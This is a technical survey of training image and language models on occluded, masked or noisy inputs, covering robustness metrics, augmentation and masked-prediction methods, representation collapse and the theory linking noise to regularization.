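# Training on occluded and corrupted inputs to make learned representations robust

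## What a robust representation is and how it is measured

Training on occluded and corrupted inputs is a way of making neural networks less sensitive to damaged data. A network that classifies clean photographs well may fail when a hedge covers half of a car or the camera is out of focus. To prevent this, engineers blur the training pictures, cover parts of them or add random noise, and train the network either to give the right label anyway or to restore what is missing. The aim is an internal description of the picture that depends on the car and hardly at all on the hedge. Most of the research concerns images, though language models have long learned in a similar way, by predicting missing words.

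### From photograph to label

A network that names the make and model of a car in a photograph, x, has two parts. The encoder, f, turns the photograph into a list of numbers, z = f(x), called the latent representation or code. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a typical encoder reduces them to 768. The classifier uses only those 768 numbers to name the car. In a second version of the photograph, x̃, a hedge hides part of the car. If the hedge changes the code greatly, the classifier receives a code unlike those in its training data and may name the wrong car.

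Some training methods add a decoder, g, which turns the code back into a picture. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a decoder to fill in the hidden parts of pictures, then discards it and keeps the encoder. The hidden fraction of the input is the masking ratio, ρ. The paper divides each picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, so ρ = 0.75 leaves 49 of the 196 patches visible.

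An encoder that has learned without labels still needs a classifier. The simplest is a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed as a measuring instrument. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the encoder frozen. Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer because it measures the representation without changing it.

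The probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract the label, which differs from how much information the code holds. No layer of a network can add information about the car that the photograph lacked. Yet when Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder and classifier together on labelled data. The two procedures can give very different results for the same encoder. He and colleagues report 73.5% accuracy with a linear probe, 81.0% after fine-tuning only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks, and 84.9% after fine-tuning all of them. Across their training variants, the probe and fine-tuning results were largely uncorrelated. A poor probe score may therefore mean only that z holds the information in a form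 that no linear rule can use. Probes are still useful for ranking encoders. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that probing best predicted rankings on other datasets on average, although fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels better predicted results after fine-tuning on other datasets.

A probe leaves f unchanged, so the probe's accuracy and the distance between f(x) and f(x̃) concern the same codes. Fine-tuning changes f, so a stability measurement made beforehand applies only to the original encoder. Relating stability to accuracy after fine-tuning therefore requires measuring stability again on the fine-tuned encoder, as *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) does.

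### Noise, blur, occlusion and chosen perturbations

A perturbation is any change to the input that leaves the correct label unchanged. Noise alters pixels at random. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so the lettering on the car's badge disappears while the outline remains visible. Neither hides a definite region, so ρ does not apply, and researchers grade severity by the strength of the noise or the width of the blur.

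Occlusion hides a region completely, and the type of occluder matters. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) separates two effects, the loss of visible detail and the distraction caused by the occluder's own texture. A plain grey patch mainly causes the first, while a hedge causes both. The tests use photographs of 196 kinds of car, partly covered by either uniform grey or cut-outs of real foliage, smoke and rubble. When the same region is covered, the difference in accuracy between grey and foliage gives an estimate of how much the distraction lowers accuracy.

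ρ counts area and takes no account of importance. A hedge over 40% of the picture may hide mostly road and sky, or it may hide the grille and badge that tell one model from another. Shrivastava and colleagues exploit this to build a harder test. They estimate from the network's attention weights (which govern how much each patch contributes to the result) which patches matter most for the prediction, and mask those first.

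Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, change each pixel by at most ε, an amount too small for a person to notice, without hiding any part of the picture. They use the encoder's gradients to find the change that moves the picture's code furthest, or that moves it towards the code of another chosen picture.

Random and deliberately chosen perturbations need separate tests, because a model can have high average accuracy and still do very badly in the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur in the real world. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most harmful perturbation within a small size limit.

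### How far the code moves

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature. The first is representation stability, which is how little the representation changes when the input is perturbed. Shrivastava and colleagues use the word in this sense, and stability can be measured without labels. The second is accuracy retention, which is how much classification accuracy is kept when the input is perturbed.

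The most common measure of stability is the cosine similarity of the clean and perturbed codes:

cos(z, z̃) = (z · z̃) / (‖z‖ ‖z̃‖), where z̃ = f(x̃).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two codes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on length, so a code that shrinks to half its size still scores 1. A high value means little without a baseline. Suppose one class has the code (10, 1) and another has the code (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though they belong to different classes, because they have the same large first number. In such a space, a similarity of 0.98 between a clean car and an occluded one would be no evidence of stability.

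Plain distance has a similar problem of scale. In *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, which presents a computational model of sleep, Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2022) note that absolute distances in latent space are hard to interpret. They divide the average distance between the codes of clean pictures and their occluded versions by the average distance between codes of different classes. A ratio of 0.2 means that occlusion moves a code a fifth of the distance that typically separates two classes.

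Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure robustness without labels. They point out that some regions of latent space are more densely packed than others, so no fixed distance counts as small everywhere. They therefore report a quantile, which is the share of randomly drawn pairs of pictures whose codes are no further apart than f(x) and f(x̃). They also define the breakaway risk, the probability that the worst perturbation within the budget moves a picture's code closer to the code of another, randomly drawn picture than to its own clean code.

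Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of codes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks, and it works equally well for comparing clean and perturbed pictures. One table records how similar the codes of, say, a thousand clean photographs are to one another, usually by the dot product. A second table does the same for the occluded versions. After centring, which removes the effect of the average code, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables (*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025). It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the pattern of similarities among the photographs is the same with and without the occlusion, up to a common scale.

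CKA compares only the pattern of similarities among codes, so it does not change if all the codes rotate together or grow by the same factor. This makes it suitable for comparing two separately trained networks, whose axes have no common meaning, but less suitable here, where one classifier must handle both sets of codes. If occlusion reversed the sign of every number in every code, CKA would be 1, cosine similarity would be −1, and a two-class linear classifier with its boundary through the origin would reverse every answer.

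CKA can also exaggerate differences between representations. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving a single code far enough away drives CKA close to zero in a large dataset, even if all the other codes stay put. They also prove that shifting a whole group of codes can sharply lower CKA even though the same linear boundary still separates the groups by the same margin. They cite earlier experiments in which removing minor directions of variation lowered probe accuracy considerably but barely changed CKA. I would therefore use CKA to describe geometry and never as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

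### How much accuracy survives

To measure retention, Deperrois and colleagues train a linear probe on the codes of clean pictures and test it on increasingly occluded pictures. This gives a curve of accuracy against ρ. Gijzen and colleagues summarize such a curve by the area under it, AUC_occ. Dividing this area by the width of the range of ρ gives the average accuracy over that range.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models are tested at ρ = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first scores 90, 80, 60 and 20%, and the second scores 70, 68, 65 and 54%. Joining the points with straight lines gives both an average of 65%, but the first is the better choice when occlusion is light and the second when it is heavy. At ρ = 0.9 the second retains 77% of its clean accuracy and the first only 22%, though much of that advantage comes from the second model's lower clean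 accuracy. A report that gives a single figure should therefore also give the clean accuracy, the full curve and the chance level, which is not always one divided by the number of classes. In the house-number dataset that Deperrois and colleagues use, which has ten digits, always guessing the most common digit scores 18.9%.

Accuracy can fall on shifted data even when the encoder's codes still hold the label in a form that a linear classifier could read, because the existing classifier was fitted to clean codes. To separate the classifier's share of the loss from the encoder's, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, freeze the encoder and retrain the linear classifier on a small amount of shifted data. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on clean images of cars to 60% on occluded ones, and a classifier retrained on occluded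 codes reaches 80%. The old classifier then accounts for 20 of the 30 lost points, and the representation for the other 10. Which number matters depends on whether occluded examples are available for retraining, since without them all 30 points are lost.

ImageNet-C is the standard benchmark for corruptions other than occlusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five levels of severity. None of them puts another object or a blank patch in front of the subject, though snow and frost come closest. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

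Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by adding up its error rates over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it measures only how much accuracy falls under corruption. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but its error on clean pictures is only 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Its lead is therefore smaller on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, and by the relative score the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet.

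ImageNet-C has two weaknesses. At severity 5 the damage often obscures the object, so *SwordBench* (2026), a later test suite for image representations, leaves that level out. A wrong answer on a picture that no longer shows its subject is hardly a failure of robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) also observe in *LAION-C* that collections of pictures from the web already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a high score from a web-trained model may reflect exposure in training. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five intensities. Two of the distortions cover the object with stickers or geometric shapes.

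### Why stability alone proves little

If an encoder returns the same non-zero list of numbers for every picture, the hedge cannot change the code, so cosine similarity is exactly 1. But the classifier cannot use that code to tell pictures apart, so its accuracy is that of chance. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that networks that learn to map similar pictures to similar codes can collapse to such a constant unless something in the method prevents it.

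A representation that was perfectly stable at every ρ would give all photographs the same code. At ρ = 1, a grey mask turns every photograph into the same grey rectangle, which has one code. If no photograph's code changed as ρ rose to 1, every photograph must have had that code from the start. A representation that tells cars apart must therefore let some codes change as ρ increases.

Rescaling is a subtler way to look stable. Let two classes lie 10 units apart and let occlusion move a code by 2. Divide every code by 10 and the shift is only 0.2, an apparent tenfold improvement. The classes now lie 1 unit apart, however, so the ratio is 0.2 as before, and a linear classifier with weights ten times as large gives exactly the same answers. The measures react differently to these two manipulations:

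| Measure | Constant encoder | All codes divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from f(x) to f(x̃) | 0 (best possible) | a tenth of its former value |
| Cosine similarity | 1 (best possible) | unchanged |
| Breakaway risk | 0 (best possible) | unchanged |
| Distance quantile | 1 (worst possible) | unchanged |
| CKA | undefined (0/0) | unchanged |
| Shift divided by distance between classes | undefined (0/0) | unchanged |
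| Occluded accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 1 (best possible) | unchanged |
| Accuracy on occluded pictures | chance | unchanged |

Even the ratio of shift to class distance does not determine how many answers change, because an average of distances leaves out the direction and starting point of each shift, which matter as much as its size. If the classes are 10 units apart and the boundary is midway, a code at the centre of its class can move 2 units towards the other class and still be 3 units from the boundary. The same shift puts a code that started 1 unit from the boundary on the wrong side. A shift parallel to the boundary changes no answer, however long it is.

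Deperrois and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in a trained model. When they left out one phase of its training, the codes for occluded pictures were still close to those for the clean originals, but the codes as a whole were poorly grouped by class.

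## Ways of training with occluded or corrupted inputs

A training method cannot reward stability alone, because a network that gives every input the same code is perfectly stable. Each method therefore damages the input and sets a task whose answer depends on the picture. The network might have to name a car behind a hedge, restore the pixels that the hedge covers, or predict the code that an encoder gives to the undamaged photograph. A constant code makes the first two tasks impossible but the third trivial, so methods that predict codes need an additional safeguard against it.

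### Predicting the label

Occlusion augmentation hides parts of labelled training pictures and keeps the labels. Most versions fit one pair of formulas:

x̃ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ v, L = ℓ(c(f(x̃)), y).

The mask m is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and v contains the values that fill the hidden pixels. The classifier c gives each label a probability, and the loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label y. If the network gives the right make of car a probability of 80% on the whole photograph and 50% on the occluded one, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.69. Training adjusts f and c together to reduce the loss. For blur or noise, x̃ is the blurred or noisy picture and the loss stays the same.

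Cutout uses the simplest mask, a square of fixed size. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) pick a random pixel in each training picture and set the square around it to zero, with a new position each time the picture is used. Because they first normalise the data to have a mean of zero, the square is roughly the average colour of the dataset rather than black. They chose the side length by trying several on a held-out tenth of the training data. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, this gave 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and 8 pixels on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes).

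Cutout's 16-pixel square has a quarter of the area of a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but it hides only 19% of the picture on average, because part of the square falls outside when its centre is near the border. A square centred in the top left corner hides just 6%. DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square overhang the border was critical for good accuracy, and they suggest that the network needs some examples in which most of the picture is visible. Keeping the square inside the border but applying it to only half of the pictures worked about as well. Their first version masked the regions that had most strongly activated the network in the previous pass through the data. They dropped this targeting because random squares did equally well and were much simpler.

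*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 cells of 56 by 56 and hides each cell independently with probability 0.5. On average ρ is 0.5, and about four pictures in five have between 6 and 10 hidden cells. Because the hidden cells can be scattered, one draw may hide a dog's head and hind legs but leave its body visible, which a single rectangle could not do. The next draw hides other cells. At test time, the network receives the whole picture.

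Singh and Lee chose the fill colour carefully because the network trains on pictures with holes but is then used on whole ones. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ·xᵢ, over a small window of pixels. Inside a hole of colour v, the sum is Σ wᵢ·v. If v is the mean colour μ of all training pixels, this equals the filter's average output over ordinary windows. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018), in an extended version of the paper, report that this choice was crucial for the network to behave similarly in training and testing. Mean fill reduces the mismatch between training and test inputs but does not remove it, because it matches only the filter's average output. Outputs from ordinary windows vary around the mean, while a filled window always gives the mean itself, and the later layers are not linear.

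Random Erasing varies the size and shape of the hole as well as its position. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, use the following procedure:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the picture unchanged.
2. Otherwise, draw the area of the hole, Sₑ, between 2% and 40% of the picture, and the ratio of its height to its width, rₑ, between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. Set the height to √(Sₑrₑ) and the width to √(Sₑ/rₑ), and draw a random position for the top left corner.
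4. If the rectangle does not fit inside the picture, go back to step 2.
5. Give every pixel in the rectangle its own random value between 0 and 255.

In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an area of 20% and a height-to-width ratio of 0.5 give a hole 71 pixels high and 142 wide. Large rectangles fail the test in step 4 more often than small ones, so the average hole covers less of the picture than 21%, the midpoint of the range. Random pixels and the mean colour worked about equally well as fill, and both worked better than black or white.

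All these methods show the network each picture either damaged or whole in a given training step. In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) instead copy each batch, occlude one copy and train on both together. The two versions of a picture have the same crop and differ only in the holes, and the loss averages over them. They found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet benefited from Hide-and-Seek masks only with this pairing, and that leaving random pictures whole was not enough.

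Even when training pairs clean and occluded versions of an input, the loss compares only the classifier's outputs, not the representations, so it doesn't penalize a shift in the representation parallel to the classifier's decision boundary. Occlusion augmentation therefore directly trains the model to stay accurate under occlusion, but trains its representations to stay stable only as far as the classifier needs.

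### Mixing two pictures and their labels

A grey hole wastes part of the training picture. CutMix fills it with the same region of another training picture and changes the label to match. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, combine pictures A and B as follows:

x̃ = m ⊙ x_A + (1 − m) ⊙ x_B, ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B.

They draw λ, the share of picture A that remains, uniformly between 0 and 1. The pasted box is √(1 − λ) times as wide and as high as the picture, so its area is 1 − λ of the whole. For λ = 0.75 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the box measures 112 by 112, and the target is 75% the label of A and 25% that of B. As *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) writes it out, the loss is the sum of two ordinary label losses, weighted by area:

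L = λℓ(c(f(x̃)), y_A) + (1 − λ)ℓ(c(f(x̃)), y_B).

The pasted region looks more like a real occluder than a grey square does, because it has its own edges and texture. But CutMix also trains the network to label the occluder and to lower its confidence in the car as the occluder grows, neither of which is part of recognising a car behind a hedge. The label weights, like ρ, depend only on area. If the pasted region covers a quarter of the image and shows only the road in front of car B, the target still assigns 25% to car B.

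### Restoring the clean input

Labels are expensive, and a picture can serve as its own answer. An autoencoder turns an input into a code and then back into the input. If the code is at least as large as the input, the network can solve this task by copying. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, blocked this solution by damaging the input and keeping the clean version as the target:

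L = ‖x − g(f(x̃))‖².

For each example, Vincent and colleagues choose a fixed fraction of the input's numbers at random (in effect ρ) and set them to zero. The encoder computes a code from the result, the decoder reconstructs the full input from that code, and training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the clean input. The formula uses squared error, but for pixels between 0 and 1 they use cross-entropy, which treats each pixel as a probability. At ρ = 0.25, a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 196 of its 784 numbers set to zero. The encoder has no record of which ones, so a zero may be a hidden part of a stroke or a pixel that was already black, and the encoder must use the rest of the digit to distinguish them.

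Networks with several layers were hard to train in 2008, so Vincent and colleagues trained them one layer at a time. Once the first layer had learned to denoise pictures, they gave it clean pictures and collected its codes. They then corrupted those codes, trained a second layer to restore them, and repeated the process for each further layer. Finally, they added a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on clean labelled data, so they used corruption only to pretrain the encoder.

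A longer paper, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, compares three kinds of damage: zeros at random positions, added Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to their lowest or highest value. It also splits the loss in two:

L = α Σ_damaged (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + β Σ_intact (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. With α = 1 and β = 0, which the paper terms full emphasis, only the damaged numbers count, and the network spends no capacity on reproducing what it already has.

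Isolated missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, so Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Context Encoders*, removed whole regions, up to a quarter of the picture, and trained a convolutional network to fill them in. They set the removed pixels to zero in data centred on zero, as in Cutout, and computed the loss only on those pixels. At first they always removed the central square, but the network learned features tied to the fixed edge of the hole, which were of little use on pictures without a hole. Removing scattered blocks or irregular shapes at random positions gave much more general features.

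A large hole can be filled in many plausible ways. If a hedge hides a wheel, the wheel may be dark or light, and a blurred average of the two gives the smallest squared error on average. To get sharp pictures, Pathak and colleagues added an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell real pictures from filled-in ones and the first learns to produce pictures that the second mistakes for real. Training became unstable when they combined this loss with the encoder they used for learning features, so they used only the squared error to train the networks behind their classification results.

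### One picture through a masked autoencoder

The masked autoencoder of He and colleagues keeps the full-emphasis loss but changes how the hole reaches the encoder. Earlier methods put something in the hole. MAE leaves the hidden patches out, which it can do because a Vision Transformer processes a picture as a list of patches and accepts lists of any length. With the ViT-Base encoder that Shrivastava and colleagues study, one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes this course:

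1. The program cuts the photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each has 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which makes 768 numbers.
2. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers (the equal size is a coincidence) and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.
3. The program shuffles the list, keeps the first 49 vectors and drops the other 147, so ρ = 0.75.
4. The encoder adds one extra vector, the class token, which can gather information about the whole picture. It passes all 50 vectors through 12 layers, in which each vector draws on all the others.
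5. The program adds 147 copies of a single learned vector, the mask token, to the encoder's output. It restores the original order and adds the positions again, since otherwise all the blanks would be identical.
6. A decoder, smaller than the encoder, predicts 768 pixel values for each patch.
7. The loss is the mean squared error over the 147 hidden patches, or 112,896 numbers:

L = (1/147) Σ_hidden (1/768) ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖².

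After training, the encoder receives all 196 patches. Leaving patches out during training also saves computation, because the work of comparing every vector with every other grows with the square of their number, and 50² is about 6% of 197². In a variant, He and colleagues subtract each patch's mean from its pixels and divide by its standard deviation, so that the target is the pattern within the patch rather than its brightness. This improved accuracy slightly.

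He and colleagues also tried giving the encoder mask tokens in place of the hidden patches, and linear-probe accuracy fell by 14 points. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between pretraining, when most of the encoder's input is mask tokens, and later use, when none of it is. Leaving the hidden patches out avoids this mismatch but not the one that arises when something covers an object. During pretraining the MAE encoder receives only patches from the original photograph, so it learns to cope with missing patches but gets no practice in disregarding misleading ones, such as those from a hedge pasted over a car.

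BERT, the language model that made masked pretraining popular, applies the same idea to words. It typically hides 15% of the words and predicts them from the rest, and as in MAE, only the hidden positions count towards the loss. For each hidden position, BERT outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If "car" and "van" fit a gap equally well, it can give each a probability of 50%, whereas a network that predicts pixels by squared error has to blend equally plausible fillings into one image.

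### Predicting the clean latent representation

Much of what a pixel loss measures, such as the exact position of every leaf, is irrelevant to the label. A masked network can instead predict the code of the hidden part. The best-known version for images is I-JEPA, short for image-based joint-embedding predictive architecture. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, restate its loss, which in the notation used here is

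L = ‖h(f(x̃), p) − sg(f̄(x)ₚ)‖².

The context encoder f receives only the visible patches. The target encoder f̄ receives the whole picture x, and f̄(x)ₚ is its code for the hidden positions p. The predictor h is trained to predict that code from the context encoder's output and the positions p. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only f and h to match it.

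The masks are large blocks. The program draws four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the picture, and one context block covering 85 to 100%, then removes from the context any part that overlaps a target. Four non-overlapping targets would hide 60 to 80% of the picture, but targets may overlap, so ρ varies from picture to picture.

data2vec applies one recipe to images, speech and text. A student network receives the masked input and is trained to predict a teacher network's representation of the whole input at the hidden positions, averaged over several of the teacher's upper layers. data2vec has no separate predictor as large as I-JEPA's, so most of the computation that recovers this representation happens in the encoder.

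A large hole is still ambiguous when the model predicts codes instead of pixels. A gap between a pavement and a parked car could hold a pedestrian or a fire hydrant, and training with squared error then pushes the prediction towards the average of their codes, much as it produces blur in pixels. Giakoumoglou and colleagues address this by giving the predictor a random vector of 128 numbers, so that different draws lead to different predictions. During training, one small network outputs a distribution for this vector from both the context and the target, and another outputs one from the context alone. A penalty on the difference between the two distributions limits how much information about the target the vector can carry. After training, only the context-based distribution is needed.

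### Why predicted codes can collapse

In representation collapse, f and f̄ give every picture the same code. The predictor h then only has to return that code, and the loss is zero, the lowest value possible. This can happen because the targets are outputs of a trainable network, so training can make them all alike. A constant code does not minimize a pixel loss, because the targets are photographs, which training cannot change. The best a decoder could do with a constant code is output the average training picture every time, and its error would be large.

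I-JEPA's protection is to keep the target encoder out of the optimisation. The weights of f̄ are a moving average of those of f. After each training step,

θ̄ ← μθ̄ + (1 − μ)θ,

where θ and θ̄ are the weights of the two encoders and μ (here a number, not a colour) rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. At the start, each weight of the target encoder thus moves 0.4% of the way towards its counterpart. Together with the stop-gradient, this prevents training from adjusting the targets directly to suit the predictions. It works in practice, but a pair of constant encoders would still have zero loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that the moving average gives no explicit control over how the codes are distributed.

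Other methods change the loss to penalize an encoder that gives every picture the same code. VICReg adds a penalty when any of the numbers in the code varies too little from picture to picture. It adds a second penalty when two of the numbers vary together, because otherwise the encoder could avoid the first by repeating one useful number 768 times. LeJEPA pushes the codes of the whole dataset towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Identical codes would have no spread, so LeJEPA doesn't need the moving average.

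Contrastive losses prevent collapse by comparing each picture with others. Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, built such a version of MAE, called C-MAE. It makes two copies of a picture, and each copy shows the patches that the other hides. With s for the cosine similarity of two codes after small additional networks have processed them, the loss is

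L = −log [ exp(s(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z₁, zⱼ)/τ) ],

where z₁ and z₂ are the codes of the two copies, the sum runs over z₂ and the codes of other examples, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss is low only if z₁ is closer to z₂ than to the rest. If all codes are the same, every term in the sum is equal and the loss is the logarithm of their number, which is 5.5 for 256 candidates. Kong and Zhang also had to alter the colours of the copies. They suspected that two sets of patches from one photograph share a palette, which would let the network match them without recognising anything.

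C-MAE explicitly trains for agreement between differently occluded copies of the same input. Kong and Zhang argue that the original MAE loss does this indirectly, through the decoder.

### What current encoders use

Large image encoders released in 2025 combine several of these tasks. Meta's DINOv3 matches the codes of different crops of a picture and also predicts the codes of masked patches. A moving-average encoder produces the targets for both tasks. Google's SigLIP 2 learns mainly from captions and adds masked prediction of codes late in training. Neither model reconstructs pixels. Research on both predicting codes and reconstructing pixels continues in 2026. Giakoumoglou and colleagues keep I-JEPA's block masks and moving average, while Shrivastava and colleagues analyse MAE in its original form.

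| Method | What is hidden | What the network predicts | Labels needed | Invariance to occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, Hide-and-Seek, Random Erasing | a square, grid cells or a rectangle | the label | yes | direct for the answer, indirect for the code |
| CutMix | a box, under part of another picture | both labels, in proportion to area | yes | indirect; the answer has to change with the area |
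| Denoising autoencoder | random pixels, or all pixels under noise | the clean input | no | indirect |
| Context encoder | regions of up to a quarter of the picture | the hidden pixels | no | indirect |
| Masked autoencoder | 147 of 196 patches | the hidden pixels | no | indirect |
| BERT | about 15% of the words | the hidden words | no | indirect |
| I-JEPA, data2vec | blocks of patches; in data2vec also speech or text | the clean code at the hidden positions | no | direct for the predicted code; for the encoder's own code, indirect in I-JEPA and closer to direct in data2vec |
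| C-MAE | complementary sets of patches in two copies | which code belongs to the other copy | no | direct, after small additional networks |

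## Theory: why noise and random masking reduce sensitivity

The loss of a denoising autoencoder compares images rather than codes, but it still makes the encoder less sensitive to noise. A short calculation shows that weak input noise acts, on average, like an extra term in the loss that penalizes a network whose output changes steeply with its input. Random masking adds a similar penalty, which favours models that rely on several clues instead of one.

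### How noise becomes a penalty

Let r(x) = g(f(x)) be the reconstruction, the combined result of encoder and decoder. Take a picture with a single pixel, x, and add noise ε with mean 0 and variance σ². If the noise is weak, r is nearly a straight line over the distance ε:

r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + r′(x)ε.

The slope r′(x) is the change in the output per unit of change in the input. The squared error is then

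(r(x) + r′(x)ε − x)² = (r(x) − x)² + 2(r(x) − x)r′(x)ε + r′(x)²ε².

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because positive and negative values of ε cancel. The average of ε² is σ², which leaves

average loss ≈ (r(x) − x)² + σ²r′(x)².

With x = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a network that copies its input exactly has a slope of 1 and a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. A network that returns 0.9 times its input has a loss of 0.01 + 0.081 = 0.091. The second network's copy is slightly wrong, but its loss is lower because it passes on less of the noise.

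A real picture has many pixels, and r has a slope for every pair of output pixel and input pixel. The table of all these slopes is the Jacobian, J_r(x), with the entry ∂rᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. Its squared norm, ‖J_r(x)‖², is the sum of the squares of all entries. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has variance σ² in each, the products of noise in different pixels also average to zero, and

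E‖r(x + ε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²,

where E stands for the average over the noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove this for squared error and Gaussian noise that does not depend on the picture, in the limit as σ goes to zero. They also assume that the reconstruction of a clean picture approaches the picture itself as the noise vanishes. They need this because r is usually curved, and the curvature adds the term σ²(r(x) − x)r″(x) to the one-pixel loss. That term also has a factor of σ², so it is negligible beside the penalty only if r(x) − x is small.

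The idea is older than denoising autoencoders. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derived the penalty for networks trained on labelled data, where the target is a label instead of the clean input. Even the best output can then have a large error on a single example. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show a car, the best output is 0.7, while each label is 0 or 1. Bishop showed that the curvature term still drops out at the minimum, because the best output is the average label for that input, so the errors average to zero.

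With the logarithmic loss that classifiers use, Bishop's penalty gives some pictures more weight than others. If a two-class classifier turns a score into a probability p with the logistic function, the penalty multiplies the squared slopes of the score by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Noise therefore flattens the score mostly around pictures whose classification is uncertain.

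The penalty also depends on how much the noise varies in each direction. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, the penalty becomes the trace of JΣJᵀ. For example, noise that brightens or darkens all pixels together penalizes only sensitivity to brightness. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) applies this to a decoder that turns brain recordings into speech. It adds artifact noise to the recordings during training, so the penalty is strongest in the directions in which artifacts vary most. Because the penalty depends on the noise used, training with one kind of noise is not guaranteed to protect against another.

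### Which variation a denoiser keeps

The penalty by itself would favour a constant output, which has no slopes at all. The reconstruction error prevents this, and in a linear model one can calculate exactly where the two balance. Take one direction of variation in the data, such as overall brightness, with mean 0 and variance v. A denoiser that multiplies it by w has the average loss

(1 − w)²v + w²σ².

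The first term is the signal the denoiser loses, and the second is the noise it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = v/(v + σ²). *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper, 2018) derives this solution for every direction at once, and in a linear model it holds for noise of any strength. With σ² = 0.1, the denoiser keeps 0.91 of a direction with variance 1 but only 0.09 of a direction with variance 0.01. Copying the second direction in full would let through noise with ten times the variance of the signal.

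This selective shrinking can make a code more robust in a way that uniform rescaling cannot. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and separates two makes of car, while 99 others each have variance 0.01 and are irrelevant. Noise with σ² = 0.1 in each direction moves an unshrunk code by a mean squared distance of 10. If the encoder shrinks the directions selectively, the mean squared shift is 0.16 and the variance of the useful direction is 0.83, so the ratio of shift to useful variance falls from 10 to 0.2.

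The same calculation shows how noise can do harm. If the make of car depends on one of the 99 weak directions, such as a small difference between two badges, the ratio rises from 1,000 to about 2,000. The denoiser is trained without labels, so it weights each direction only by its variance. Pretorius and colleagues therefore advise tuning the noise level on held-out data.

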